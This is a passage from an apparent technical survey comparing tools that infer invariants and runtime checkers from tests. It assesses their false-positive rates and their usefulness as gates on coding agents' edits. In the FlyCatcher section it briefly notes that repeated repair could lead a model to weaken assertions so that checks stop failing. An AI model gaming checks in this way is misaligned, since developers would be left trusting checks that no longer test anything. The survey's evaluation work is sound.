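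| Total time | 566 minutes | 2,817 minutes |
| Total disk space | 27 GB | 827 GB |
| Cost of using the model | About $55 | None |

A false positive here is an invariant that held in the tests but doesn't follow from the program's logic and its programmers' apparent intent. One researcher rewrote Daikon's output as Java so that the reviewers wouldn't know which tool had produced each invariant. Two others independently judged the 100 sampled invariants and agreed on 89, and a third settled the rest.

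Samples of 50 are large enough to show that Oca's false-positive rate was lower. The usual 95% intervals are far apart, at about 10% to 31% for Oca and 63% to 86% for Daikon. These intervals are probably too narrow, because all 100 invariants came from 19 methods and a misleading set of tests for one method could produce several errors. The samples are too small to give a reliable rate for any single project.

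Some earlier work reported better results for Daikon. *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants* (Ernst, 2000) concluded that test suites found in practice tend to be adequate for inferring invariants. In experiments with ESC/Java, a tool that tries to prove properties without running the program, Ernst and colleagues reported that more than 95% of Daikon's invariants were provable. The programs, tests and standard of judgement all differed from those in the Oca study, so the two figures can both be right, but a project can't assume that its own results will resemble the better one.

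Even 18% would be a high error rate for an edit gate. Oca reported 20,518 held invariants for the six projects sampled. If the sample is representative, about 3,700 of them are false. Most might never trigger an alarm, because later tests may have the same gaps as the earlier ones. But each could block an agent that adds a test for an input the project should accept.

The bug experiment tested whether the invariants could detect real faults. For each of 25 past bugs, Arvan and colleagues inferred invariants from the buggy version of the program without using the tests that reveal the bug, then ran those tests. A tool counted as exposing the bug if they violated at least one invariant that held throughout the tests of the fixed version.

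One of the bugs was in a method that adds up squared errors. Such a sum can't be negative, but rounding could make the method return about −0.000000000000007. Both tools had inferred from the other tests that the result is at least zero, so both exposed the bug. Oca also proposed a version of this invariant that allowed for the value "not a number", which the method's documentation says it returns when it has too little data.

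Most of Oca's lead over Daikon, nine bugs to four, comes from one project, Apache Commons Collections, where Oca exposed all five bugs and Daikon exposed one. Of the other 20 bugs, Oca exposed four and Daikon exposed three. Arvan and colleagues included only projects that both tools could process within 72 hours, which excluded 11 of the 16 they tried. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that Oca detects more bugs in general. Both tools missed most of the bugs, even though the researchers supplied inputs known to trigger them.

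The 2007 description of Daikon includes the results of side-effect-free methods among the values it can examine, although Arvan and colleagues say that Daikon can't, by design, express invariants that call project methods. They ran Daikon with its default settings, so a more careful configuration might have narrowed the gap with Oca. The share of Oca's invariants that called project methods varied widely, from 2% in Hudi, a data-storage system, to 44% in Dubbo, a framework for communication between services.

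Oca took less time in total because Daikon was very slow on a few projects. Netty, a networking library, accounts for more than half of Daikon's time. Daikon was faster on four of the 11 projects, including Spring, where it took about 2 minutes and Oca took 91. Model costs averaged about $5 per project.

Oca doesn't test whether a candidate held by chance. It reports a candidate that the tests evaluated only once, as long as the result was true. Arvan and colleagues argue that a small set of targeted candidates makes statistical filtering unnecessary. A proposal from a model that has read the code is based on more than a pattern in the values, but one execution still gives a false candidate very little chance to fail.

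Oca also doesn't take version history as input. The current tests reflect some of that history, because developers often add a test when they fix a bug, but they don't include the reasons given in commit messages and reviews.

### Invariants for whole classes

Oca attaches each invariant to one method, but some invariants apply to an entire class. A class invariant must hold before and after every public method runs, though a method may break it temporarily while running. For instance, in a balanced search tree, the heights of each node's left and right branches must differ by at most one after every insertion or removal.

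*ClassInvGen* (Sun, Agashe and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to write both the invariants and the tests that filter them. The tests call the class's methods in various sequences but don't specify the expected results, so the model doesn't have to predict them. ClassInvGen picks the set of tests that runs the most lines of code and checks every candidate invariant at the start and end of each public method. If a candidate fails to compile or fails a test, the model gets the error message and up to three chances to repair the invariant.

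On nine standard data structures in C++, the model alone produced about 25 invariants per structure, and 77% passed a separate set of unit tests. After filtering and one round of repair, about 22 per structure remained, and all passed. Sun and colleagues also reviewed the remaining invariants by hand and judged them correct.

This is a favourable setting. Textbook data structures are short and have well-known invariants, which the model had probably seen many times in training. The researchers also fixed several bugs in the code beforehand, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with faulty code.

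To find out whether the invariants added anything to the unit tests, Sun and colleagues made many small changes to the programs, such as replacing 0.75 with −0.75. The unit tests missed 1,057 of the changed versions, and the invariants caught 118 of those (11%). The number caught ranged from none for the balanced tree to 33 of 101 for a resizable array. Some of the missed changes don't affect the program's behaviour, so no check could have caught them all.

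ClassInvGen produced a more realistic result on Z3, a tool for solving logical formulas that other software uses to verify programs. The researchers chose a class of about 1,600 lines and removed the checks that its developers had written. One of Z3's main authors then reviewed the 56 invariants that ClassInvGen generated, many of which repeated one another:

| Judgement | Distinct invariants |
|---|---|
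| Correct and useful | 11 |
| Correct, with limited use | 5 |
| Correct but useless | 16 |
| Incorrect | 2 |

The 11 useful invariants included both checks that the researchers had removed. A typical useless invariant was that a Boolean variable is either true or false. Such an invariant is harmless in an edit gate, but it takes time to check and lengthens the list for anyone reviewing it.

The generated tests can also rule out good invariants. A test might remove an item from an empty stack, which no correct program would do, and the resulting failure would count against a true invariant.

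Sun and colleagues ran Daikon on the same generated tests and then filtered its output with the separate unit tests. Of the 47 invariants that survived, 7 were still wrong. One stated that the elements of a resizable array are always in increasing order, because both sets of tests happened to add them that way. Another stated that a queue's maximum size is always 10. A second set of tests removes few false invariants if it uses the same convenient inputs as the first. Most of the 40 correct invariants were of little value: 27 stated that an object's pointer is never null and doesn't change, and 6 that a count is never negative.

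### Properties that explain a failing test

*SEMLOC*, by Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), provides another comparison between a model's properties and Daikon's. The system, SemLoc, locates the faulty line in a function when some of its tests fail. One example is a function that turns a list of numbers into probabilities. It should first subtract the largest number from each entry, so that later calculations don't overflow, but the buggy version adds it:

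```python
m = max(xs)
shifted = [x + m for x in xs]    # should be x - m
```

Some tests pass because the result is still correct for small numbers. Every test runs the same lines, so a record of executed lines can't identify the fault. A language model can generate the constraint that no shifted value should be positive, and SemLoc inserts it as a check directly after the second line.

Yang and colleagues compared such constraints with Daikon's invariants on 809 real bugs from Python projects. They inserted both kinds of property in the same way, then ranked lines of code by which properties the failing tests violated.

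| Source of properties | Properties per program | Faulty line ranked first | Faulty line in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 3.4 | 32.2% | 65.0% |
| Daikon | 78.0 | 3.8% | 10.0% |

In 451 of the 809 programs, the failing tests violated none of Daikon's invariants. Adding those invariants to the model's constraints worsened the ranking for both models the researchers tried, because the extra violations often pointed to lines away from the fault.

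But the comparison gives the models a large advantage. They were told that the function was buggy, given the failing tests with their error messages, and asked for constraints that would be true in passing tests and false in failing ones. Daikon was given only the passing tests. An edit gate has to learn its invariants before an agent makes a mistake, when no failing test exists, so SemLoc's results don't show that a model would produce the right property in advance.

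The constraints were also often wrong. Yang and colleagues measured how often by running the same constraints on the fixed programs. The shares below are of all constraints that at least one test evaluated.

| | Failing tests violated it | No failing test violated it |
|---|---|---|
| Held in the fixed program | 27.4% | 32.0% |
| Failed in the fixed program | 29.5% | 11.0% |

About 40% of the constraints therefore described something that the correct program doesn't do. Slightly more than half of the constraints that the failing tests violated were wrong. For example, one buggy function computed a position as `size/2 - 1`, and the fix rounds the division down with `size//2 - 1`. A model wrote the constraint that the position must not equal `size/2 - 1`. This flagged the buggy line, but it would also reject the correct code for every even size.

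SemLoc can use a wrong constraint because it treats a violation only as a hint about where to look. A model changes the suspected line, and SemLoc reruns all the tests. About 90% of successful patches changed the faulty line, whether the constraint behind them was right or wrong. An edit gate that used such constraints without a similar second check would reject correct edits.

### What the tests can't rule out

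Tests can run every line of a program and still fail to expose a false invariant. A single call covers all of the `increase` function, yet every call with `y = 1` supports the wrong rule. A project could generate more tests, but the evidence on how much this helps is mixed. ClassInvGen removed every incorrect invariant that the researchers could find in its nine small programs. According to Arvan and colleagues, Balestra and colleagues (2026) used model-generated tests to filter another invariant tool's output and eliminated at most 12% of its invalid assertions.

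A generated test also can't show why a candidate invariant fails. The candidate may be wrong, the program may have a bug, or the input may be one that no caller should supply. Daikon and Oca always treat the candidate as wrong.

This becomes a serious problem when the program is already faulty. In the buggy probability function, the passing tests use the lists [0, 1] and [−1, 0, 1]. The shifted values are 1 and 2 for the first list and 0, 1 and 2 for the second. These runs contradict the correct rule, that no shifted value is positive, and support an incorrect one, that no shifted value is negative. Daikon's chance test would probably suppress the incorrect rule after so few samples, but with more tests on similar inputs, Daikon could report it. If an agent then corrected the function, the shifted values would include negatives, and the gate would block the fix for violating the learned invariant.

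Faulty code doesn't always lead to a faulty invariant. In the squared-errors example, both tools learned the correct rule from the buggy version because the tests used for inference never triggered the bug. A tool is more likely to learn the bug as a rule when the tests trigger it regularly without failing. A language model can sometimes avoid this by reading the documentation, but it also reads the faulty code and may propose a property that describes the bug, which the tests would then confirm.

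In the payments service, a tool that runs the old refund test could learn that when the refund function returns, total refunds don't exceed the charge. That invariant is checked only in the refund function, which the agent's bulk refund code never calls. A class invariant on the purchase object would cover more of the program, but the new code writes directly to the database, so the check would fail only if a test made an excessive bulk refund, then loaded the same purchase and called one of its methods. If the tool learned its invariants after the faulty code was added, such a test would cause it to discard the correct rule.

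Daikon and Oca also make little use of the assertions in existing tests. Both record values, and Oca uses test failures to detect side effects, but neither treats a developer's assertion about the expected result as a rule for the code. Other tools do build checkers from such assertions. New tests in later commits provide further evidence, since they may falsify an invariant that the old tests could not.

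## Turning single tests into checkers for any execution

A developer's test states what the program should do, which recorded values alone can't show. But it states this for only one workload, meaning one particular sequence of operations and inputs. A checker has to state it for every workload, and the test doesn't say how to get from one to the other. A small test for a list shows the difficulty:

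```python
def test_add():
    items = ItemList()
    items.add(1)
    assert items.size() == 1
```

The number 1 in the last line has at least three readings:

| What the 1 stands for | General rule | Expected size after `add(7)` and `add(9)` |
|---|---|---|
| The element added | The size equals the latest element | 9 |
| A constant | The size is always 1 | 1 |
| The count | The size equals the number of additions | 2 |

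All three rules fit the test, but only the last gives the right answer for the longer workload. Even it fails once a program removes an element, which the test never does. A person can choose the right rule by knowing what a list is, but a tool needs either other tests that contradict the wrong rules or a language model that can interpret names such as `add` and `size`.

### Broken promises that tests already covered

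Real systems often violate guarantees that their own tests check. In *Demystifying and Checking Silent Semantic Violations in Large Distributed Systems*, Lou, Jing and Huang (2022) studied 109 silent failures in nine distributed systems (programs, such as databases, that run across several machines). In a silent failure, the system violates one of its guarantees without crashing or reporting an error. In 73% of the cases, the test suite already contained a test of the violated guarantee, and 68% of the failures violated a guarantee that had existed since the system's first stable release.

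One of the nine systems was ZooKeeper, which other programs use to share small records. It arranges the records as nodes in a tree. An "ephemeral" node should last until the client that created it disconnects. Users kept finding ephemeral nodes that remained after their clients had disconnected, for reasons that had little in common, including a race between two operations, an error handler that skipped a step, and a change to the machine's clock. After fixing a bug, developers usually add a regression test to check that it hasn't come back. The test recreates only one cause, so it still passes when something else causes the same failure.

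### Event rules from past failures

Lou, Jing and Huang's tool, Oathkeeper, is the closest precedent for joining a project's history with its tests. Its input is a list of commits that fixed past failures, each with its regression test. From these it infers rules about events, which are function calls and changes to variables. It has 18 templates, including these:

```text
p ⇒ q          a call to q follows every call to p
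s↑ ⇒ k↑        a change to k follows every change to s
(s = c) ⊕ q    q never happens while s equals c
p + Δt ⇒ q     q happens a time Δt after p
```

The second template can express the promise that when the list of connected clients changes, the list of ephemeral nodes changes too. The third can express that a read-only server accepts no writes.

Oathkeeper processes each past failure in five steps:

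1. It runs the regression test on the fixed version and records the events.
2. It fills in the templates with those events and keeps every rule that the recording satisfies.
3. It removes the fix, runs the same test again, and keeps only the rules that the buggy version breaks.
4. It runs the rest of the test suite on the fixed version and drops any rule that a test contradicts.
5. It attaches the surviving rules to the running system and checks them every second.

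Suppose the two runs of a regression test produce these events:

```text
fixed version    open   close   snapshot   open   close
buggy version    open   close   snapshot   open
```

Three rules of the form p ⇒ q hold in the fixed version: `open ⇒ close`, `snapshot ⇒ open` and `snapshot ⇒ close`. The buggy version breaks `open ⇒ close` and `snapshot ⇒ close`, so Oathkeeper keeps those two and drops the other. The real rule is `open ⇒ close`; `snapshot ⇒ close` holds only because the test happened to take its snapshot before the last session closed. Step 4 removes `snapshot ⇒ close` only if another test takes a snapshot and closes nothing afterwards. KNighter also compares the code before and after a fix, but it analyses source code rather than executions.

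Lou and colleagues applied Oathkeeper to 26 past failures in ZooKeeper, the file system HDFS and the messaging system Kafka, and obtained 1,644 rules. They then reproduced seven failures that had appeared 9 to 34 months after the old ones, and the rules detected six. For example, Oathkeeper learned rules from a bug that let a client create an ephemeral node while its session was closing. Those rules caught a later bug in which a different race during session expiry left ephemeral nodes behind.

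Lou and colleagues chose new failures that broke promises related to the old ones, so six out of seven is not a general detection rate. In a doctoral thesis, Lou reports a broader test with 22 ZooKeeper failures. For 16 of them, the rules learned from a failure detected only that failure. The rules learned from each of the other six detected a median of five failures. A few fixes therefore yield widely useful rules, but the rules from most fixes may never detect another failure.

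A rule is active only if the event on its left side occurs. Under ordinary workloads, 11% of the ZooKeeper rules, 66% of the HDFS rules and 48% of the Kafka rules were active. Among the active rules, 4% in ZooKeeper, 9% in HDFS and 12% in Kafka raised false alarms. For HDFS this means roughly 70 faulty rules out of 800, which a project would have to find and remove before using the rest in an edit gate. With every rule switched on, the systems handled 1.27% less work on average.

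Event rules can't compare amounts, so Oathkeeper couldn't learn that total refunds must stay below the original charge. But if the old bug fix in the payments service put the guard in its own function, Oathkeeper might learn a rule that a call to the guard precedes every change to the refund total. The agent's bulk refunds would break this rule because they never call the guard. However, Oathkeeper records changes to variables in memory, so it would miss code that writes straight to the database.

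### Reusing the test's own assertion

In *Deriving Semantic Checkers from Tests to Detect Silent Failures*, Lou, Parikesit and colleagues (2025) present T2C, a tool that keeps the developer's assertion and generalises the code around it. T2C uses program analysis and no language model. To see whether such generalisation was feasible, they first examined 210 tests from six distributed systems. Of these, 183 contained assertions, and about two thirds of those looked general enough to apply in production. In 20% of them, the developer had hard-coded the expected value. For example, a test may check that `foo%20bar` becomes `foo bar` without showing how to compute the answer for other text.

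One test that T2C can generalise concerns snapshots in HDFS, which are frozen copies of a directory. In simplified form:

```python
def test_snapshot_length():
    fs.create("/dir/file")
    fs.append("/dir/file", 1024)        # add 1,024 bytes
    fs.create_snapshot("/dir", "s1")
    fs.append("/dir/file", 10)
    assert fs.snapshot_length("/dir", "s1", "file") == 1024
```

T2C splits it into a condition and a check:

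```text
condition   create($file)   append($file, $n)   create_snapshot($dir, $name)   append($file)
check       the copy of $file in snapshot $name still has length $n
```

To build the check, T2C starts at the assertion and works backwards through the test, collecting the statements that produce the compared values. It stops at any statement that would change the system, since a checker should only observe. To build the condition, it runs the test and records the operations the system receives before the assertion. It then replaces each concrete value with a symbol, using the same symbol wherever the same value appears, so that the checker can match the file in `create` to the file in `append`.

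But equal values can be a coincidence. In the list test, T2C could give the element and the size the same symbol, which is the first wrong reading in the table above. A condition can also be too strict. The snapshot test appends to the file once after the snapshot, but a real client might append three times, and the promise would still apply. T2C therefore creates variants of each condition by removing, repeating or swapping operations, or by allowing an extra one.

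T2C then filters the checkers by running each one in its original test in place of the assertion, where it should pass. It also runs each checker during other tests and discards any that raises an alarm. A checker based on a wrong interpretation of the list test would raise one as soon as another test added a different number.

From 2,172 suitable tests in ZooKeeper, HDFS and the databases Cassandra and HBase, T2C produced 672 checkers that survived. Lou and colleagues then reproduced 20 silent failures, drawn at random from issues that matched words such as "corrupt" and "inconsistent". They ran four kinds of checker on each:

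| Checkers | Failures detected (of 20) | False alarms, by system | Average loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2C | 15 | 0.6% to 3.2% | 4.0% |
| Event rules from Oathkeeper | 5 | 3.9% to 17.9% | 1.8% |
| Relations between variables, inferred in Daikon's style | 3 | 4.7% to 22.8% | More than 50% |
| Existing tests, rerun on the live system with their original inputs | 1 | 2.6% to 68.9% (before filtering) | 2.4% |

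The tests behind the successful T2C checkers were written 3.9 years before the failures on average, so the developers had already written down the right rule, but only for one example. The snapshot checker caught a bug in which appending to a file also changed an existing snapshot. No event rule could have caught it, because the sequence of events was the same with and without the bug.

Oathkeeper's rules detected three of the five failures that T2C missed, so the two methods together detected 18. But the rules missed one of the ephemeral-node failures from which Oathkeeper had learned rules in the 2022 study, so detection may depend heavily on how someone reproduces a failure. T2C missed failures when no test covered the violated guarantee, or when the relevant test lacked a useful assertion or was too complicated to generalise.

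The table gives false alarms as a share of all checks during 30 minutes of random operations and simulated network faults. In ZooKeeper, 403 of 31,997 T2C checks raised a false alarm, and nearly all came from checkers based on two tests. The rate per check can therefore be low even when a particular checker keeps raising false alarms. An edit gate that included such a checker would repeatedly reject acceptable changes, but removing it would eliminate most of the false alarms.

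### FlyCatcher's shadow state

FlyCatcher, a system published in April 2026, gives the work of generalising to a language model. Its checkers also keep their own record of what should have happened, called a shadow state. A ZooKeeper node keeps a set of the names of its children, and a test might check it like this:

```python
def test_children():
    node = DataNode()
    node.addChild("a")
    assert node.getChildren() == {"a"}
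    node.removeChild("a")
    assert node.getChildren() == set()
```

FlyCatcher turns such a test into a checker in four stages.

**Finding the methods that change state.** A model reads the test and the source of the methods it calls, then marks each call that changes state. Here it marks the creation of the node, `addChild` and `removeChild`, but not `getChildren`. A tool that looked only for names containing "add" or "remove" would miss state-changing methods with less obvious names.

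To generate the checker, the model receives the marked test, five worked examples and ten requirements, including that the checker must not change the system. It also receives other tests that use the same classes, which may show operations missing from the marked test. It doesn't receive the source of the tested methods at this stage, because it might copy their logic, including any bugs, into the checker.

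**Keeping the shadow state.** In simplified form, the resulting checker is:

```python
def check_children(call, shadow):
    expected = shadow.setdefault(call.object, set())
    if call.method == "addChild":
        expected.add(call.argument)
    elif call.method == "removeChild":
        expected.discard(call.argument)
    assert call.object.getChildren() == expected
```

FlyCatcher inserts code into the program to run this checker after every call to `addChild` or `removeChild`. The checker updates its own set of names and compares it with the real one. Unlike the original test, it doesn't depend on the name "a" or a particular order of calls. For the list test, a checker of this kind would count the additions and removals for each list, which is the correct way to generalize the 1.

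FlyCatcher rejects a checker that doesn't compile, contains no assertion, refers to methods that don't exist, or calls a method that changes state. It then runs a set of validation tests with the checker active. If any fail, the model receives the error message and tries again, up to 125 times, but FlyCatcher stops after five consecutive failures of the same kind.

One of the bugs in the evaluation made `getChildren` return an empty set whatever the node contained. After the first call to `addChild("a")`, the shadow state is {"a"} but `getChildren` returns an empty set, so the checker raises an alarm.

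### How many checkers were correct

The FlyCatcher evaluation used 400 randomly chosen tests, 100 from each of the four systems in the T2C study. The final step was to run each system's entire test suite with the validated checkers active, which exposed the checkers to workloads that had not been used to write them.

| Method | Checkers that passed validation | Checkers that also passed the whole suite |
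|---|---|---|
| FlyCatcher with Claude Sonnet 4 | 334 | 300 |
| FlyCatcher with GPT-4o | 256 | 231 |
| T2C | – | 88 |

The developers' main claim is that FlyCatcher produces 2.6 times as many correct checkers as T2C. That ratio matches the total of 231 checkers written with GPT-4o. The ratio is 3.4 for the 300 written with Claude Sonnet 4.

"Correct" here means that no test in the suite contradicted the checker. A poor checker can meet this standard if it monitors methods that few other tests call, or if its assertion is too weak to fail. Repeated repair could encourage weak assertions, since a model can often stop a test from failing by asserting less. Most of the checkers depended on repair. Without any feedback, Claude Sonnet 4 produced only 48 that passed validation. FlyCatcher also never confirms that a checker can detect a fault. For regression tests, a project could do this by running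 the checker on the version before the fix, as Oathkeeper does with its rules.

FlyCatcher, like Daikon and Oca, assumes that any failure means the candidate is wrong. If the existing tests trigger a bug without detecting it, the model may therefore rewrite a correct checker. Some tests also check for details that the project never guaranteed, and a checker built from such a test will enforce them too.

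False alarms were rare in a simulation of production use with random operations and network faults. In ZooKeeper, about 35 of 80 checkers became active and ran 5.5 million times, with 169 failures. In Cassandra, about 28 of 77 became active and ran 37,600 times without a failure. More than half of the checkers in each system never ran. As with T2C, failures are counted per check, so the totals don't show how many different checkers were faulty.

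With Claude Sonnet 4, FlyCatcher cost about $0.60 per test at October 2025 prices, or $0.80 for each checker that passed the whole suite. The median successful run took 15 seconds. Running the checkers slowed the tests by very different amounts:

| System | Test time without checkers | With checkers | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZooKeeper | 1,139 s | 1,170 s | 2.7% |
| Cassandra | 104 s | 122 s | 17.3% |
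| HBase | 4,308 s | 6,041 s | 40.3% |

These runs covered only the test files the checkers came from, where the checkers are most active, so the increase over a whole suite should be smaller. Even so, an agent working on HBase would wait about 29 minutes longer for these tests each time it submitted an edit.

### What mutants show about agents' mistakes

To see whether the checkers find faults, FlyCatcher's developers used mutation testing, which makes small deliberate changes to a program, as Sun and colleagues did with their C++ programs. Each altered copy is called a mutant, and a test or checker "kills" a mutant by failing when the mutant runs.

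The experiment covered only ZooKeeper. The tests reached 3,366 mutants and killed 1,544 of them. With the 80 checkers active, the same tests killed another 26 of the remaining 1,822, or 1.4%. The developers inspected 30 of the missed mutants and found that 18 behaved exactly like the original program, so no test could have killed them. The tests never triggered the faulty behaviour of the other 12. If that sample is typical, the checkers caught about 3.5% of the faulty mutants that the tests alone had missed.

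T2C's checkers killed 5 of the 26 mutants that FlyCatcher's checkers killed, which is the source of the claim that FlyCatcher detects 5.2 times as many. However, because T2C needed manual setup for each run, FlyCatcher's developers tried it only on those 26. The comparison therefore omits any mutant that only T2C could have killed, so the true ratio is probably lower.

This resembles the problem with coding agents in one respect, because the relevant mutants passed every test, as an agent's finished patch usually does. The experiment shows that checkers made from a project's existing tests can add some protection without anyone writing new inputs.

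The mutants are poor stand-ins for agents' mistakes. Each one damages a single line of existing code. In the Tiktoken case, the line that repairs text was intact, but a new code path skipped it. In the Django case, the agent chose a method that gives wrong results on one type of database. A mutation tool would not produce either patch by changing a condition or a return value. Mutants are also run against tests written for the correct program, whereas an agent may write tests based on the same misunderstanding as its code.

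The T2C and Oathkeeper studies used real failures instead of mutants, but people wrote the faulty code. None of the three studies ran its checkers on an agent's edits.

### When an edit makes the shadow state wrong

A shadow state is accurate only if the checker sees every change to the real state. Suppose an agent correctly adds a method to ZooKeeper's nodes that removes all children at once:

```python
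def clearChildren(self):
    self.children = set()
```

The checker for `getChildren` doesn't monitor the new method, so the two records drift apart:

| Call | Real children | Shadow state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `addChild("a")` | {a} | {a} | Pass |
| `clearChildren()` | {} | {a} | No check runs |
| `addChild("b")` | {b} | {a, b} | False alarm |

The alarm also points to the wrong place, because it appears during a call to `addChild`, which the agent didn't touch. An agent that trusted it might try to fix a method that works. If `clearChildren` had called `removeChild` for each child, the checker would have followed every step and passed, so two equally good versions of the same edit would get different results.

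Renaming a method has a similar effect. FlyCatcher identifies methods by their full name and argument types, so if an agent renames `removeChild`, the checker no longer detects any removals. Running the first stage again after each edit would only partly solve this, because FlyCatcher looks for state-changing methods among those that a test calls and would still miss new methods that no test calls.

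In the payments service, FlyCatcher might turn the old refund test into a checker that adds up the refunds on each purchase and compares the sum with the recorded total. The agent's bulk refunds write to the database without calling the refund function, so the checker's sum would be too low. The next ordinary refund on the same purchase would trigger an alarm, even if the bulk refund had been within the limit. A simpler checker could compare the recorded total with the original charge. It would need no shadow state and would raise an alarm only when the customer had received too much, though still not until the next call to the refund function.

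## Deciding which learned invariants to trust

Every method described so far lets some false invariants through, about 18% even in Oca's case. A project therefore has to choose which checks to enforce before any of them blocks an agent's edits, and its own history is the best evidence it has for making that choice.

### Replay

Replay tries out learned checks on changes that the project has already accepted:

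1. Pick a past commit and infer invariants using only the code, tests and discussions that existed then.
2. Run the resulting checks on each later commit that the project accepted.
3. Count the commits on which at least one check raised an alarm.
4. Inspect the alarms to find out which were false.

The evidence used for learning must be older than the commits used for testing. Suppose the online shop's tests used only euros until a commit in March added sales in dollars. Invariants inferred in February include `currency == "EUR"`, and replay shows that this check would have blocked the March commit. If a researcher shuffled the commits and learned from a random half, that half would probably include some code from after March, whose tests contradict the euro rule. The rule would then not be inferred, and the measured alarm rate would be too low.

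A check can also report no failures because nothing triggers it, as happened with more than half of FlyCatcher's checkers. Replay should therefore record how often each check ran as well as how often it failed.

An alarm on an accepted commit may be correct. The kernel bugs that KNighter's checkers found had been in accepted code for 4.3 years on average. Someone therefore has to inspect each alarm, or at least see whether a later commit fixed the same lines. Counting every alarm as false is simpler and gives a cautious estimate, but it penalises the checks that find real bugs.

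Degiovanni, Molina and colleagues (2023), in *Specification Inference for Evolving Systems*, give an example where the alarm would be false. A class in Apache Commons Math, a Java library, adds up numbers and keeps a count, `n`, of how many it has received. With no numbers, it used to return "not a number", and a bug fix changed the result to zero. The fix changed one property of the class and left another alone:

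```text
removed    when n is 0, the value is "not a number"
added      when n is 0, the value is 0
kept       each call to increment raises n by 1
```

If a tool had learned the first property from the old code, replay would raise an alarm on this fix, because the invariant accurately described a bug.

Replay over human commits may also give the wrong rate for agents. The agents in He and colleagues' experiment often left out changelog entries and other accompanying work, and the agent that worked on Tiktoken added a new path around an existing safeguard. People may do these things less often, so a check that rarely fires on their commits could fire often on an agent's, rightly or wrongly. A gate that runs before each file edit also checks unfinished work, such as a new model field whose migration the agent hasn't written yet, while replay covers only finished commits. A second replay over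 accepted agent patches would be closer to the intended use, but no published study appears to have tried this for learned invariants.

### How long learned invariants last

*Dynamic Analysis of Regression Problems in Industrial Systems* (Pastore and Mariani, 2017) is the closest precedent for replay. It compares base and upgraded versions of control software for robotic arms, power networks and unmanned aircraft. The method infers properties from runs of the base version and uses a form of automated proof to discard those that aren't true of it. It then checks the remaining properties while running the upgrade's passing tests. If a passing test violates a property, Pastore and Mariani assume that the developers meant to change that behaviour, so the method drops the property as obsolete. For example, "the speed is never negative" stops being true when a vehicle gains the ability to reverse.

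This assumption is fairly safe for upgrades that people have reviewed. It would be dangerous for an agent's new edit, because if the edit broke an unwritten rule but passed every test, the method would drop that rule. Pastore and Mariani report that overfitted and obsolete properties both cause false alarms, but they don't say how many properties survived an upgrade.

A property that has lasted through many versions looks more trustworthy than a new one, but it may describe a long-standing bug. *Invariant Diffs* (Joshy and Le, 2019) calls such properties version invariants and computes them by analysing the source code of 104 versions of small programs that solve mathematical problems. It suggests inserting them into the code as assertions, but also notes that when a bug fix removes a version invariant, the invariant may have described the bug. The "not a number" property would have passed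 every replay until the fix.

*Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026) measured how the accuracy of unchanging code analysers varies over a decade of C and C++ code. It found no steady decline for one analyser, Infer. For two releases of Infer, the average change in F1 score was positive at every gap from one to nine years, while for a third it was negative at six of the nine gaps. The choice of years mattered more than the length of the gap. With release 1.1 and a gap of five years, the average change was +0.019, but the change for most pairs of years was between about −0.12 and +0.13. Infer looks for general kinds of bug and doesn't learn one project's rules, so these figures aren't survival rates for learned invariants. But they are a reason to repeat a replay from several starting commits, since a single one could give a misleading survival rate.

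Some checks stop working although the rule behind them still holds. *Runtime Semantic Discovery for Evolving Action Alphabets* (2026) explains that a monitor usually refers to a fixed set of named actions, so it can become obsolete when a system's actions change, even if the system's behaviour is conceptually the same. The paper proposes matching new actions to known ones by what happens just before and after them. FlyCatcher's checker has this problem when an agent renames `removeChild`. Replay should therefore count checks that can no longer find their target separately from checks that ran and passed.

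As of October 2026, no published study appears to report what share of a project's learned invariants still holds after, say, 100 or 1,000 commits. A project's developers would have to measure this themselves.

### The false-alarm rate of a whole set

A check that looks reliable on its own can be part of an unusable set. The following figures are illustrative and assume that checks misfire independently. Suppose a gate runs 500 checks, each of which misfires on 1 good edit in 1,000. The chance that at least one misfires on a given good edit is:

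1 − (1 − 0.001)^500 ≈ 39%

Whether people and agents take alarms seriously depends on how many of them are right. Suppose that 10% of edits are harmful and that the checks catch 40% of those. Out of 1,000 edits, 100 are harmful and 900 are good:

| | Alarm on 39% of good edits | Alarm on 2% of good edits |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful edits caught | 40 | 40 |
| Good edits with an alarm | 354 | 18 |
| Share of these alarms that are right | 10% | 69% |

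The second column is calculated as if the smaller set of checks still catches 40% of harmful edits. If removing checks halved the number caught to 20, 53% of the alarms would be right, still far better than 10%.

Replay can show whether a set of invariants raises few enough false alarms. If a set raises an alarm on a share p of good edits, the chance that it raises none on n good edits is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. So if the set raises no alarms on 150 good commits, the project can be 95% confident that the set's false-alarm rate is below about 3/150, or 2%.

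Testing each check separately would take far more data. For 500 independent checks to reach a combined rate of 2%, each could misfire on only about 1 good edit in 25,000. By the rule of three, showing this for a single check would take about 74,000 good commits without an alarm, more than most projects will ever have. A project should therefore validate together all the checks it intends to enforce. It then doesn't need to assume that the checks are independent, because the count already reflects any that tend to misfire together. The commits still have to resemble future edits, and 150 commits from one long refactoring would provide less evidence than 150 unrelated ones.

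The project needs three consecutive periods of history: one to learn the checks, one to remove bad ones, and a final one to measure the set that remains. The second period can't also be used for measurement, because deleting every check that raised a false alarm during replay guarantees that the rest raised none. In the example, about 430 of the 500 checks would get through 150 commits without a false alarm, but together they would still raise one on about 35% of new good edits.

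Pruning usually works better than this, because some real checks misfire more often than others. Nearly all of T2C's false alarms in ZooKeeper came from checkers based on two tests, and even a short replay would probably expose checkers like those.

Replaying test-based checks on past commits can be slow. FlyCatcher's HBase tests took 6,041 seconds with the checkers on, so running them on 150 commits would take about ten and a half days on one machine. A project could spread the work over several machines.

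### Predicting which invariants are valid

Before language models could propose invariants, Hellendoorn, Devanbu and colleagues (2019), in *Are My Invariants Valid?*, trained a neural network to predict which invariants inferred by Daikon and similar tools are valid. Experienced programmers classified nearly 500 of Daikon's invariants from 35 methods in seven C# projects, and found only 31.7% valid, with 42.6% invalid and 25.7% irrelevant to the method.

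In one case, Daikon inferred the invalid invariant that a counter is always zero before a method increases it, because the tests called the method only once on each counter. The tests called the method many times overall, so having many samples did not prevent the error.

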